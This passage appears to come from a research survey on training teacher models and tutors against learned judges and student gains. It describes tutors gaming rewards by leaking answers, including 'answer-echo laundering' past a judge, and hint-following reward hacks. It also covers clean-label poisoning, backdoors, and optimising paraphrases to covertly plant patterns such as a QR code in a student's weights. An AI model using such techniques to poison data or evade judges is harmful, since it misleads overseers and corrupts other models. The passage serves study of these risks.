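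Suppose the question asks for the range of a function and the solution is [4, ∞). An explanation that starts with [4, ∞) makes the solution very probable, so it scores well on understanding. But a student that has seen only the question would give those tokens a low probability. If the teacher gives a token a probability of 100% and the student gives it 1%, the divergence at that token is 4.6, compared with 0.7 if the student gives it 50%. An explanation that works towards the answer in steps the student gives a higher probability has a lower surprise.

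Both parts of the reward also include a small term for the worst token. Without it, the teacher could score well despite one unexplained leap among hundreds of easy tokens.

After training, the teacher explained about 17,000 mathematics and coding problems, and new seven-billion-parameter students learned from the explanations by supervised fine-tuning. The scores below are averages over two mathematics tests and one science test.

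| What the student trained on | Average score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 39.2 |
| Explanations from a teacher without the surprise penalty | 34.1 |
| Edited reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, a far larger model | 46.6 |
| Explanations from a teacher without the worst-token terms | 47.4 |
| Explanations from a teacher with the full reward | 49.5 |

Without the surprise penalty, the teacher learned to repeat the solution as its explanation, and the student performed worse than before training. The student had probably learned to write down a finished solution instead of reasoning, and it can't do that for a problem it hasn't solved yet. Without the worst-token terms, the teacher padded its explanations with repeated steps until they were almost twice as long as DeepSeek-R1's reasoning.

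The lead over DeepSeek-R1's data is less certain than the harm from copying. One of the mathematics tests has only 30 problems, so a single extra correct answer there accounts for more than a third of the 2.9-point lead.

Cetin and colleagues also checked whether the reward predicts what students learn. They sampled 16 explanations per problem, ranked them by reward, and trained one student on each rank. The students' results had a correlation of 0.89 with the rank. However, the explanations came from the teacher before its reinforcement learning, so the check doesn't cover text that a teacher writes after long training against the reward.

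### The same method on records of agents' work

*CoT-Factory* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to a harder problem. Companies often withhold the reasoning of their best agents, so outside developers can record what an agent did but not why. The teacher fills in the missing reasoning before each recorded action, and a student then trains on the reasoning and actions together.

They took records whose original reasoning was available, hid that reasoning from the teachers, and used it as a benchmark. The table shows the success rate of the student, Qwen3.5-4B, on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks.

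| Source of the reasoning | Success rate |
|---|---|
| No further training | 18.4% |
| Reinforcement-Learned Teacher | 10.5% |
| CoT-Factory | 27.0% |
| Original reasoning | 28.5% |

Data from the Reinforcement-Learned Teacher made the student worse on this test and on all five other benchmarks. As the teacher trained, its reward rose, but its output became less varied and it followed instructions less well.

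An early sign of the problem was the student's loss on this data, which started at about 0.95. Zhu and colleagues call this unusually low compared with real reasoning. At that loss, the student already gave the average token a probability of about 39%, so it had relatively little to learn from the text. They link the low loss to a collapse in diversity, caused by training the teacher so strongly to make each action likely.

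Their description of the teacher's reward includes only the likelihood of the action, so it isn't clear whether they kept the surprise penalty. If they dropped it, the result resembles the copying failure that Cetin and colleagues had already found. If they kept it, the penalty may have contributed to the low loss, because it favors text to which the student assigns high probability.

Likelihood is also a poor guide to whether reasoning is true. *CoT-Factory* gives examples in which reasoning with wrong arithmetic or a wrong account of the situation made the recorded action more likely than the original reasoning did. Its own teacher instead learned by supervised fine-tuning on an open model's reasoning. A judge then checked each stated problem and plan against the record. The Reinforcement-Learned Teacher passed these checks on 36% of its first attempts, compared with 70% for a teacher trained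 by supervised fine-tuning.

The checks did not detect a lack of variety. Lowering the sampling temperature makes a model's word choices more predictable. When the researchers lowered it from 1.0 to 0.3, the judge still accepted reasoning for over 99% of steps, but the student's success rate on 50 tasks fell from 38.0% to 31.3%. With so few tasks, that difference could be chance, although the success rates at two intermediate temperatures were between those figures.

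### Tutors rewarded for a correct answer

The tutors described here explain in conversation to a language model whose weights never change, so whatever this student "learns" is in the text of the dialogue. The tutors therefore don't write training data, but their rewards raise the same question about what counts as learning.

Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, tested the student on the tutored problem itself, with the whole dialogue still in its context. They subtracted a penalty if any of several judge verdicts was that the tutor had leaked the answer or been unhelpful. The size of the penalty, λ, determines how much the judges' approval counts relative to the student's success.

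| Tutor | Rise in solve rate (points) | Dialogues with a leak | Pedagogy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.3 | 29.3% | −0.2 |
| Rewarded for success, λ = 0 | 36.2 | 89.5% | −2.8 |
| Rewarded for success, λ = 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% | 3.9 |
| Rewarded for success, λ = 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% | 4.4 |
| Rewarded by the judges alone | 7.6 | 3.4% | 3.9 |
| LearnLM 2.0 Flash, Google's tutoring model | 4.3 | 0.9% | 6.8 |

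The pedagogy score comes from a reward model that was not used in training. With no penalty, the tutor gave away answers, sometimes by leaving the student only a last step such as 2 + 3. The tutor trained only on the judges' approval rarely gave away answers, but its students improved less than the untrained tutor's students.

The penalty is also hard to set. Leaks rose from 10.6% at λ = 0.75 to 18.4% at λ = 1, although a larger penalty should discourage them. The increase may only be variation between runs, but a developer who had trained one tutor at each setting couldn't know whether it was.

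### EDUARDO's three conditions

*The Assistance Dilemma*, which shares two researchers with that study, tries to remove the conflict by changing the test. Its system, EDUARDO, trains tutor models with 4 to 27 billion parameters, using the learning gain of one fixed student, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, as the training signal. Three conditions determine what counts as a gain.

The student is tested on a different problem from the one it was tutored on. For example, in the tutored problem, m is a root of x² − 2x − 7 = 0 and the student must find m² − 2m + 1. The equation makes m² − 2m equal to 7, so the answer is 8. In the test problem, r is a root of x² − 5x − 4 = 0 and the student must find r² − 5r + 10, which is 14. The student can't solve the test problem by copying the tutor's answer of 8. The researchers made 8,671 such pairs.

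The student must also work from its own notes. If the tutor's full solution were still visible, the student could repeat it line by line with the new numbers. The test therefore replaces everything the tutor said with "(hidden)" and leaves only what the student wrote.

Finally, telling must have a cost. A judge checks whether the tutor made factual errors or handed over the solution, which includes naming the key method before the student has tried anything. If either check fails, the tutor gets −0.2, however much the student improved. Otherwise the reward is based on

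gain = (solve rate after − solve rate before) / (1 − solve rate before)

A student that solves the new problem in 4 of 16 attempts before the dialogue and 10 of 16 afterwards has a gain of 0.5. (If the student gets worse, the reward is the plain difference, and long-winded tutors lose part of any positive gain.)

Even when its words are hidden, a tutor can still give away the answer through the student. During development, some tutors stated the answer and asked the student to repeat it, so the answer ended up in the student's notes. The researchers call this "answer-echo laundering", and the judge's rules now forbid tutors from dictating text for the student to repeat.

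### What each condition contributed

The researchers removed one condition at a time from the four-billion-parameter tutor. An outside judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, counted handovers and rated whole dialogues from 1 to 5. The last column shows how often the pedagogy reward model from the earlier study preferred the tutor's reply to a human teacher's at the same point in a real dialogue.

| Version | Gain on new problems | Dialogues with a handover | Judge's rating | Preferred to human teacher |
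|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three conditions | 0.25 | 31% | 3.66 | 78% |
| No checks by the judge | 0.23 | 61% | 2.80 | 65% |
| Tutor's words not hidden | 0.24 | 13% | 3.18 | 65% |
| Test on the tutored problem | 0.23 | 47% | 2.72 | 56% |

The student gains practically the same amount from a tutor that hands over the solution in 31% of dialogues as from one that does so in 61%, so its test results don't distinguish them. The new test had removed the advantage of handing over the solution, but a tutor has no incentive to stop if teaching earns the same reward. The judge's checks added that incentive, so even this grounded reward depended on a learned judge.

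The evidence on hiding the tutor's words is weaker. The version that didn't hide them gave away the fewest answers, but 27% of its turns reached the student empty because the tutor ran out of tokens while thinking, and an empty turn can't contain an answer. The empty turns may also explain its lower ratings.

Each version was trained once, at one size, and tested at one checkpoint. The difference between 31% and 61% is far too large to come from the choice of test problems, but another training run might have produced different behavior. The benefit also varied among larger tutors. Training reduced handovers from 98% to 32% for the 14-billion-parameter tutor but left the 27-billion-parameter tutor at 9%.

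Good teachers assign independent work, but the reward also discouraged this. The largest tutor stopped assigning it, though it asked students to justify their answers more often, in 21.8% of its moves, up from 9.0%. Independent work helps students over several problems, and the reward covered only one.

### Fitting one simulated student

A tutor that trains with a single student may learn to correct that student's mistakes. Machine teaching has a similar problem when the teacher makes wrong assumptions about the learner, but here the tutor's assumptions can be correct for the student it trained with and still not hold for other students.

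EDUARDO tested the largest tutor with another simulated student, Gemini 3.7 Flash, in 100 dialogues. A judge's score for well-measured support rose from 0.60 before training to 0.96, and the score for avoiding too much help rose from 0.52 to 0.76. The tutor's manner therefore carried over to a different student, but it's unknown whether that student learned more, because EDUARDO measured learning gains only with the student used in training.

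The choice of simulator can affect how good the tutor is. *StudentSim* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) built simulators from the records of real learners, first training on many people's data and then specialising each simulator to one person. In chess, these simulators chose the same move as the real player 51% of the time, compared with 23% for GPT-5.4 prompted to imitate the player. Human experts rated a chess tutor trained with such a simulator as more accurate and more personalised than one trained with the GPT-5.4 imitation.

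Yang and colleagues also want a simulator to respond to guidance, which they measure by whether it switches to the correct answer after reading the tutor's advice. A simulator that accepted everything it was told would do well on this measure, but it would be a bad student to train a tutor with, because the tutor could always succeed by naming the right move.

Tests with people can avoid the problem. The survey *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) describes a five-month high-school trial in which students did better on an unassisted final exam when a system adapted the order of their practice problems than when the order was fixed.

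### Tutors rewarded for good teaching style

A developer can also reward the tutor for how well it appears to teach, ignoring the student's results. *PEARL* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a tutor on a judge's ratings of whole dialogues. The judge rated eight qualities, including accuracy, guidance, emotional support and not leaking the answer.

In the first version, the judge's average rating rose from 81.5 to 88.6, but dialogues grew from 6.8 rounds to 16.7. After other adjustments, the researchers added a length penalty, which cut dialogues from 15.0 rounds to 6.9. The rating still rose slightly, from 92.1 to 92.9, so the extra rounds were not needed for a high rating.

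Outside assessments confirm most of the improvement. The tutor's average score from an independent judge rose from 69.1 before training to 84.2 after, and teachers who didn't know which tutor was which preferred the trained one about two-thirds of the time. But the training judge ranked the trained tutor slightly ahead of GPT-5.1, while the independent judge and the teachers ranked it behind. This is a mild case of the usual problem with training against a judge, which is that scores from that judge rise more than quality does. Chang and colleagues did not test whether students could solve new problems afterwards.

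In studies that measured both, teaching ratings often don't match student gains. Of the tutors Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues trained, the one with the largest gain had the lowest pedagogy score. LearnLM 2.0 Flash had the highest pedagogy score in that study but raised the solve rate by only 4.3 points. In *The Assistance Dilemma*, ratings varied widely while gains stayed level. However, EDUARDO's full training at 27 billion parameters raised both the student gain, from 0.22 to 0.29, and the judge's rating, from 4.20 to 4.50.

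Ratings also disagree with one another. Before training, EDUARDO's 14-billion-parameter model gave away the solution in nearly every dialogue, and Gemini rated it 1.24 out of 5. Yet the pedagogy reward model scored its replies above a human teacher's 70% of the time. Chang and colleagues found that this reward model agreed with experienced teachers on 50.7% of 300 pairs of dialogues, about chance. It may do better on single replies, which is how *The Assistance Dilemma* used it. Gemini's ratings also put the full version of EDUARDO first in the experiment on the three conditions.

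Even counts of leaks depend on the judge. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, without further training, leaked the answer in 29% of dialogues, while *The Assistance Dilemma* reported 93%. The later study's broader definition of a leak probably explains much of the difference.

Most research on tutors relies on ratings. Of the 88 studies that Adak and colleagues coded, 77 evaluated the quality of the teaching, but only 34 reported what happened to the learner or the task afterwards.

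### What the student can see during the test

When a teacher model is rewarded for its student's success, its easiest strategy depends on what the developer lets the student see during testing. If the student can see the whole explanation or dialogue, the teacher can earn reward by giving away the answer, so the developer needs a penalty large enough to outweigh that reward. If the student can see only its own notes, giving away the answer no longer earns reward, but a teacher that already tends to do it may continue.

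Cetin and colleagues could not have solved their problem by hiding the explanation from the student. The student's weights were fixed while the teacher trained, so the explanation could affect the student only while it was in view. SOAR could hide all the teacher's exercises during the test because its student had already trained on them.

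## Ordinary-looking data that changes the student in a chosen way

If a tutor gives away the answer, a judge can find it in the dialogue. Other effects on a student may come from data that shows no visible trace of them. Researchers who study image classifiers have long known how to build training images that each pass inspection but still make the classifier do what an attacker wants. Their work bears on whether a judge could, even in principle, predict the data's effect on the student by reading every item.

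### Poisons with correct labels

A clean-label poison is a training example that looks right and has the correct label, but is built to change the learner in a chosen way. In *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) used such poisons to make a network misclassify one particular test image. They took a network that already recognised many kinds of object and retrained only its last layer to tell dogs from fish, using 1,800 photographs and one poison. To a person, the poison looked like an ordinary photograph of a dog, and its label was "dog". But they had altered its pixels slightly so that the network's internal representation of it nearly matched that of the test image, a fish. Training the network to classify the poison as a dog therefore made it classify the fish as a dog too.

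The attack worked in all 1,099 trials, each with a different target image. An earlier method had worked in 57%. Accuracy on other images, which was 99.5% without the poison, fell by only 0.2 percentage points on average, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the attack.

The attack succeeded every time partly because the setting was easy. The last layer had 2,048 adjustable weights and only 1,801 examples to fit, so it could fit all of them, including the poisoned one. When Shafahi and colleagues trained all the layers of another network, the network could change its internal representations and separate the poisoned examples from the target again. The attack then needed about 50 poisoned examples and succeeded at most 60% of the time.

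*Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) makes a network trained from scratch misclassify a particular picture by altering other, correctly labelled images in its training data. Training on the altered images pushes the network's weights in the same direction as training on that picture with the wrong label. Adding the mislabelled picture itself would be simpler, but anyone who checked the labels would notice it. On ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs, altering only 0.05% of the images was enough for the attack to succeed 80% of the time.

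A judge that can look inside the network is more likely to catch the older kind of poison. *Deep k-NN Defense against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks* (2019) notes that poisoned frog images still look like frogs to people, but the network's internal representations of them change noticeably. A filter can therefore look for frog images whose nearest neighbours in those representations are airplanes. But Geiping and colleagues report that filtering did little better than guessing against their poisons, which were distributed much like clean images. Differential privacy, which limits how much any one example can affect training, did reduce the attack's success, but getting the success rate below 15% lowered accuracy by more than 20%.

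The same images also affected different students differently, so inspecting the images alone could not have predicted the effect on each student. In a benchmark on small images, poisons that Geiping and colleagues had computed on one type of network succeeded 45% of the time against that type and 8% of the time against a less similar one. Computing the poisons on several types at once raised the 8% to 35%.

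### Patterns that students use and people miss

Such small changes can matter because a network may rely on patterns that people don't notice. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, tested this by building a dataset that looked mislabelled. They altered each photograph slightly so that a trained classifier put it in the wrong class, then labelled it with that class. In one version the wrong class followed a fixed rule, so every dog might be labelled "cat", for example. They trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs.

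On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, the new network was right 43.7% of the time, where guessing would give 10%. A network that had learned only what people see would have done worse than guessing, because it would have labeled dogs as cats. The new network must have learned from the tiny alterations, which contained patterns that also occur in real cats. When Ilyas and colleagues chose the wrong classes at random, accuracy was 63.3%, compared with 95.3% for a network trained on the original data.

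A person checking this dataset would have rejected it as useless. Approving a clean-label poison is the opposite mistake, but both happen because the judge and the student respond to different things in the data.

*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) argues that some adversarial examples contain no such patterns and exploit only flaws specific to one network's weights. The same distinction may apply to texts from a teacher that has learned to fool its judge. If the judge overrates a text because of a pattern that the student also responds to, the student may well learn that pattern. If the error comes from a quirk of the judge's own weights, the text might only waste some of the student's training.

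### Rewarding a paraphrase for its effect on the student

An attacker can change a pixel by a tiny amount but can't do the same to a word, so methods for images don't transfer directly to text. Thrush and colleagues avoid this difficulty with Dataset Policy Gradient, which trains a teacher by reinforcement learning. They prompt the teacher, a one-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2, to rephrase a Wikipedia article. The reward for each paraphrase is its influence on some chosen property of the student, calculated exactly through the student's training.

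They define that influence by giving every paraphrase a weight of 1 in the student's training and asking how the final result would change if one paraphrase counted slightly more. Suppose the student ends with a score of 0.500 on the chosen property, and would have ended with 0.502 if one paraphrase had counted 1% more. The reward for that paraphrase is 0.002/0.01, or 0.2. The reward is zero if a paraphrase makes no difference and negative if it works against the goal. Thrush and colleagues can compute all the rewards together by working backwards through a single training run, so they don't have to retrain the student for each paraphrase. The property only has to be differentiable, meaning that it changes smoothly with the student's weights.

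They also prove that these separate rewards move the teacher in nearly the right direction. Ideally, one would change how often the teacher writes each paraphrase, sample a new dataset and train a new student on it. Their method keeps the old dataset and changes how much each paraphrase counts. If the changed teacher would write a paraphrase twice as often, that paraphrase counts double. Both procedures push the student's weights in the same direction on average, but their random variation differs because counting one paraphrase twice is not the same as training on two different paraphrases. They prove that this difference matters little if the student trains on large batches and the learning rate is small enough for the number of training steps.

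The proof assumes plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and a convex loss, where every local minimum is also a global minimum. Neither assumption holds for the students in the successful experiments. The theorem therefore explains why the method is reasonable, but the evidence that it works on language models comes from the experiments.

### A QR code in GPT-2

In the main experiment, the student was GPT-2, and the chosen property was a pattern in 441 of its last-layer weights, arranged in a 21-by-21 grid. Each cell was one colour if its weight rose during training and another if it fell. In each of 200 rounds, the teacher wrote 98,304 paraphrases, and a fresh copy of GPT-2 trained on them for 96 steps. At the end, the pattern was a QR code that a phone could scan.

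The code is visible only when someone subtracts GPT-2's original weights from the new ones and keeps just the signs. Thrush and colleagues' optimiser settings limited each weight's total movement to about 0.0005, so the code may not have visibly changed what GPT-2 wrote.

They tried other targets too, and the text did not always stay ordinary.

| Effect that earned the reward | The teacher's text at the end | Could a reader guess the effect? |
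|---|---|---|
| QR code in 441 weights | An ordinary paraphrase, in the one published sample | No |
| The number 67 drawn in 42 weights | Paraphrases with some clumsy wording | No |
| Smaller weights in the whole last layer | Gibberish | No, but the text is obviously wrong |
| Better prediction of Spanish | Stories in Spanish | Yes |
| Better prediction of a random 32-character identifier | The identifier, followed by unrelated mathematics | Yes |

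The paraphrases in the second row have some flaws. One biography of a rally co-driver opens by offering to help and saying it needs to correct some errors. A judge of writing quality would probably lower the score for that, but nothing in the text would point to a drawing of a number. In the third row, an ordinary judge would have protected the student, since any quality check would reject the text.

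### Why cruder estimates of influence failed

A common shortcut estimates influence from a single SGD step by comparing directions, much as OptimSyn does. For the number 67, the teacher did not learn to produce the pattern from rewards based on SGD. Rewards based on Adam, the optimiser most developers use, worked much better. Only the version that followed all 96 steps got every square right, and it took two attempts with different articles.

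The SGD versions failed even when the student itself trained with SGD, so ignoring the real optimiser can't be the whole explanation. Another likely reason is that SGD moves each weight in proportion to its gradient. If one square's weight has gradients a hundred times larger than another's, the first square dominates the reward and the teacher learns little about the second. Adam rescales each weight's steps by the recent size of its gradients, so all the squares count about equally.

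The cruder estimate worked on a less precise target. Thrush and colleagues measured a one-billion-parameter Llama student's perplexity on Spanish stories, which is roughly the number of words the model is choosing between at each point. Perplexity was 204 before training and 218 after training on an untrained teacher's paraphrases. With a teacher that had learned from single SGD steps, it fell to 54, although that teacher's text was not in Spanish and someone who checked only its language would have expected no benefit. With the Adam version, which wrote in Spanish, it fell to 31. The SGD teacher may have picked up the storytelling style of the test passages, since the Adam teacher seems to have learned that style before it switched to Spanish.

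### How far the result reaches

The method needs full access to the student's weights and to every step of its training. The students were small, with at most about a billion parameters, and the effects were harmless. Thrush and colleagues ran the QR experiment once and did not test it on articles the teacher hadn't trained on, though they did run that test for the number 67. They also used no judge or KL penalty, so it's unknown whether a teacher could still write the QR code if it had to satisfy a strict judge of quality.

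There is some evidence that the effects can carry over to another student, at least a closely related one. The teacher trained to improve a Llama chat model's Spanish also improved the base model, whose perplexity fell from 163 to 20.

Thrush and colleagues warn that attackers could use this kind of control to write subtly poisoned data that gives a model a chosen bias or behaviour. Training data can also cause harm without such precise control. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, makes it misbehave far outside that subject.

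### Instructions that state the hack openly

Biddulph and Carroll (2026) found the opposite in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*. They also optimised text to change another model's behaviour, but the text was an instruction that the model read before each task, and the model's weights stayed fixed. A strong language model, such as Gemini 3 Pro, read the current instruction and some of the other model's answers with their rewards, then proposed a revised instruction. The method kept the proposals that raised the reward and repeated the process.

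All three of their tasks had a flaw in the reward. In one, half of the multiple-choice questions contained a hint pointing to a wrong answer, and the model earned reward for following it. For one type of hint, the best instruction was to look for a black square next to one of the options and choose that option regardless of the facts. With this instruction, the model followed the hint on every question that had one. Its reward was 0.89 out of 1, but its score for correct answers was 0.39.

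Across the tasks, instructions that led to frequent hacking usually described the hack in plain words. When Biddulph and Carroll trained the same model with ordinary reinforcement learning on the same flawed rewards, it also learned to hack, but the hack appeared less consistently in its written reasoning. Written instructions are also easier to repair. When another language model deleted the lines about the hack, hacking fell and the score on the real objective rose.

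In most runs, Biddulph and Carroll asked the optimising model to look for hacks, which would naturally make its instructions more explicit about them. They report that the instructions still revealed hacking better than the trained model's reasoning did without this request. They also studied only hacks simple enough to carry out without reasoning, which favours the instructions in this comparison, because a complicated hack would probably show up in the reasoning too.

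A few instructions caused hacking without describing it. In an early version of a word game, the instructions told the model never to use a weak link between two words and always to finish in exactly three words. The model often couldn't do both, so it used a weak link without saying so. In another task, the model responded to users with delusional beliefs and got more reward for agreeing with the trusting ones. One instruction recommended jargon such as "Quantum" and "Surveillance", which the model used to support the delusions. Biddulph and Carroll think that a careful reader would notice such lines. That seems likely for a page of instructions but much less likely for 98,304 paraphrases.

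### Why the instructions were readable

An instruction affects a model through its meaning. To follow an instruction to choose the option with the black square, the model has to understand it, and a judge that reads the same language can understand it too. Training data can also change a student through its meaning, but it doesn't have to. Every text that a student trains on changes many weights, including many that have nothing to do with the text's subject, so a biography of a rally driver can raise or lower a weight as well as any other text.

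The effect can also be spread thinly over many examples. The QR code has 441 squares, and the teacher used 98,304 paraphrases to write it, or about 223 for each square. Even a judge told about the code would find very little evidence of it in any single paraphrase.

The search method also affects whether people can understand the text it finds. In Biddulph and Carroll's method, a language model thinks about what earned the reward and writes its conclusion in sentences. They point out that other methods, which search through tokens or follow gradients, have found instructions that work but that people can't understand. *MetaPoison* (2020), an earlier attack on image classifiers, also found its poisons by optimisation rather than by a human-designed rule, and suggests that they are hard to detect because people can't easily interpret them. Biddulph and Carroll's instructions were probably readable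 because of both how they acted on the model and how the optimising model found them.

The chosen effect also matters. Thrush and colleagues used the same method for every row of the table, but while the obvious way to teach a model Spanish is to write in Spanish, there is no obvious text that would make a QR code appear in its weights.

### What a judge would have to know

A dataset's effect depends on the text, the student and the training procedure. In the threshold case, the same two examples taught one student the correct threshold and misled another. A judge that is given only the text therefore can't reliably predict that effect.

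A judge that also had the student's weights and the exact training procedure could train a copy and examine it, but it would have to check for the right thing to find the change. Testing the dog-and-fish classifier on ordinary photographs would miss the one fish it misclassifies, and reading GPT-2's output would not reveal the code.

In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) prove a related result that without assumptions about the structure of the data, nobody can distinguish a pattern planted by a backdoor attack from a natural one. In a backdoor attack, the attacker adds training examples that make the model behave differently when an input contains a certain trigger, such as a mark in the corner of an image. If most photographs of camels contain sand, sand predicts camels in the same way that a planted mark would.

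Khaddaj and colleagues make detection possible by assuming that the planted pattern is the strongest one in the data. Under that assumption, their method has theoretical guarantees, and it works well in practice. The assumption probably doesn't hold for data like Thrush and colleagues', where the effect is spread thinly over 98,304 paraphrases, so the method offers little reassurance there.

### Intent and accident

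In the poisoning attacks and the QR experiment, someone chose the effect and then optimised the data for it, using a student or a similar model. A teacher rewarded only by a judge has no such guidance. If the judge gives two paraphrases the same score, the teacher has no direct incentive to prefer one that would write part of a QR code into the student over one that would not.

Without that incentive, a dataset would be very unlikely to produce such a specific effect by chance. Any dataset will make the 441 weights rise or fall in some pattern, but if each direction were equally likely, the odds of matching one chosen pattern would be about 1 in 10¹³³.

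Accidental harm is much more likely than an accidental QR code, because a student can get worse in many ways. The judge's preferences can cause some of this harm. RePro's quality-only teacher had no incentive to mislead, but it still put a false date in its Gallipoli essay. A teacher may also pass on its own traits through data that never mentions them, which researchers call subliminal learning.

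Rewards based on the solve rate do not create a direct incentive for hidden effects either. In R-Zero and SGS, the teacher receives its reward for each question before the student trains on it. If a developer instead added up the teacher's rewards over several rounds, the teacher could gain from data that changed the student in ways that made later rewards easier to earn.

The incentive appears when the reward depends on how training changes the student, as with SOAR's measured progress and the influence estimates in SynPro, Montessori-Instruct and OptimSyn. These rewards favour any data that raises the student's score on the chosen tasks, whether or not a reader could tell why it works. This is mostly an advantage if the developer has chosen the tasks well, and it allowed SOAR's teacher to improve students using questions whose answers were often wrong. But the same reward would also favour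 data that raised the score in an unwanted way, for example by teaching the student to guess answers from a question's format.

A teacher can shape the student more precisely when its reward is more detailed. SOAR gives one noisy reward to each dataset of 64 questions, which comes to at most 800 rewards in a run of 200 steps. Thrush and colleagues' teacher received nearly 20 million exact rewards, one for each paraphrase. It seems very unlikely that SOAR's teacher could have learned anything as intricate as a QR code.

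Rewarding the teacher for how highly a learned judge scores the trained student's answers would be riskier than rewarding it for the student's score on problems with known solutions. The teacher could increase its reward by writing data that teaches the student to exploit the judge's errors. The data itself would not need a high score from the judge, so checking its quality might not prevent this.

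Adding a term for influence on the student to a judge's quality score could make the training data harder to inspect. Clean-label poisons have to affect the model trained on them while looking normal, and a teacher trained on this combined reward likewise has to write text that influences the student and looks good to the judge. SynPro's reward has this form, but its influence term measures something useful, and its students also improved on text unlike their training data. If the influence term measured something harmful, by mistake or through tampering, the quality score would favour the harmful texts that the judge could not tell from good ones.

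## What the student takes over from a flawed teacher

RePro directly measured how much worse a student does when its teacher has trained only against a learned judge. Most research on how flaws pass from one model to another is evidence only by analogy, because the teachers' flaws come from other sources, such as imperfect imitation, an odd instruction or deliberately bad examples. In the one partial exception, a chess experiment, a judge helped shape the teacher but did not score the training data.

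### Imitating an imperfect teacher

Distillation means training a student model to imitate a teacher model's outputs. In *On Teacher Hacking in Language Model Distillation*, Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025) asked whether a student can get closer to its teacher while getting further from the truth. To measure distance from the truth, they used a third model, the oracle, whose answers counted as correct by definition.

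The oracle had three billion parameters. The teacher and the student were smaller models, first trained on a limited number of the oracle's answers (25,000 for a summarising task). A student with 250 million parameters then used 200,000 prompts to learn to match an 800-million-parameter teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, without further use of the oracle.

Tiapkin and colleagues measured the student's distance from the teacher and from the oracle on prompts outside the training data. In one run, the teacher answered each prompt once and the student trained on these answers for 50 passes. The student's distance from the oracle fell at first and then rose, while its distance from the teacher kept falling. They call this teacher hacking, and it is a form of over-optimisation in which closeness to the teacher is the proxy.

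The problem did not occur when the teacher wrote new answers for every pass, when the student wrote the answers and the teacher supplied its probabilities for them, or during the first one to three passes over the fixed answers. Tiapkin and colleagues also tested less varied data, keeping the number of answers the same but drawing them from a half or a fifth as many prompts. The student ended up further from the oracle, though its distance from the teacher hardly changed.

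The student got closer to both the teacher and the oracle when it trained on fresh answers than when it trained on fixed ones. So the damage came from training too long on a limited sample of the teacher's answers, not from imitating this teacher. A teacher whose output has narrowed under a judge may therefore be a riskier source, since even a large dataset from it contains little variety. Fresh answers can't remove errors that the teacher makes consistently, because a student that imitated the teacher perfectly would be as far from the oracle as the teacher is.

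Developers have no oracle for real tasks, but they can measure the student's distance from the teacher. With fresh answers, this distance fell in a straight line on logarithmic scales, but with fixed answers it left that line at about the time the hacking began, so a departure from the line could warn of hacking.

### When the teacher scores the student's own text

In on-policy distillation, the student writes the responses and the teacher only scores them. Each token's score is

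log(teacher's probability) − log(student's probability)

so the teacher does the job of a judge. Cui, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation*, studied a case in which this went badly wrong. The teacher was Qwen3-4B, the student was Qwen3-1.7B-Base, and the test was competition mathematics.

| | Accuracy | Average length in tokens | Responses that hit the length limit | Severely repetitive responses |
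|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 19.6% | 3,090 | 2.1% | 0% |
| Student before training | 0.2% | 1,180 | 4.1% | 4.2% |
| Student after training | 5.4% | 8,160 | 99.4% | 38.0% |

The student can't have learned to write long, repetitive responses by copying the teacher, which almost never writes them. Cui and colleagues found the cause when they ranked the untrained student's responses by the teacher's average score. The top tenth were unusually long and repetitive, and almost none were correct. Such responses were rare at first, but training made them common.

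A likely reason is that repeated text is easy to predict. If the teacher and the student both give the next token in a loop a probability of 98%, that token's score is 0. A token in an ordinary solution might get 20% from the teacher and 40% from the student, for a score of −0.69. A long loop would then have a higher average score than an ordinary solution.

Larger teachers, with 8 and 30 billion parameters, gave higher scores to the same kind of text. With a different pair of models, the teacher gave higher scores to correct and shorter responses, and the student's accuracy rose from 20.9% to 37.1% without severe repetition. The outcome therefore depended on how well the teacher scored the student's text, which was not evident from the teacher's own writing.

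Cui and colleagues fixed the failing case by ignoring every response that reached the length limit. Average accuracy over four benchmarks rose from 10.2% to 13.2%, even though this left only about a tenth of the responses. Starting from a student that had already had supervised fine-tuning gave 16.4%, partly because that student was better to begin with.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

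In the original experiment on subliminal learning (Cloud et al., 2025), a teacher model instructed to love owls wrote sequences of numbers. A student fine-tuned on those numbers also came to prefer owls, provided it had the same base model as the teacher.

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that helps to explain this. Suppose that teacher and student start with the same weights, and that the teacher's weights then change by a small amount Δ. Let J describe how the model's outputs on the student's training inputs respond to each weight. The teacher's outputs now differ from the student's by about JΔ. If the student takes one step of gradient descent to reduce the squared difference, with learning rate η, its weights change by

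η JᵀJΔ

The component of this step in the teacher's direction is proportional to

Δ · (η JᵀJΔ) = η ‖JΔ‖²

which can't be negative. It is positive whenever the teacher's change has affected its outputs on those inputs, whatever the inputs are about.

For example, a model's fondness for owls might depend on one weight, a, while the numbers it writes depend on a + b. Raising a by 0.1 in the teacher makes it fonder of owls and shifts its numbers by 0.1. A student that starts from the teacher's original weights and learns to match the new numbers by gradient descent will raise a and b by 0.05 each, so it takes on half of the added fondness. If the student's numbers depend on b and c instead, learning to match the teacher's numbers leaves a unchanged.

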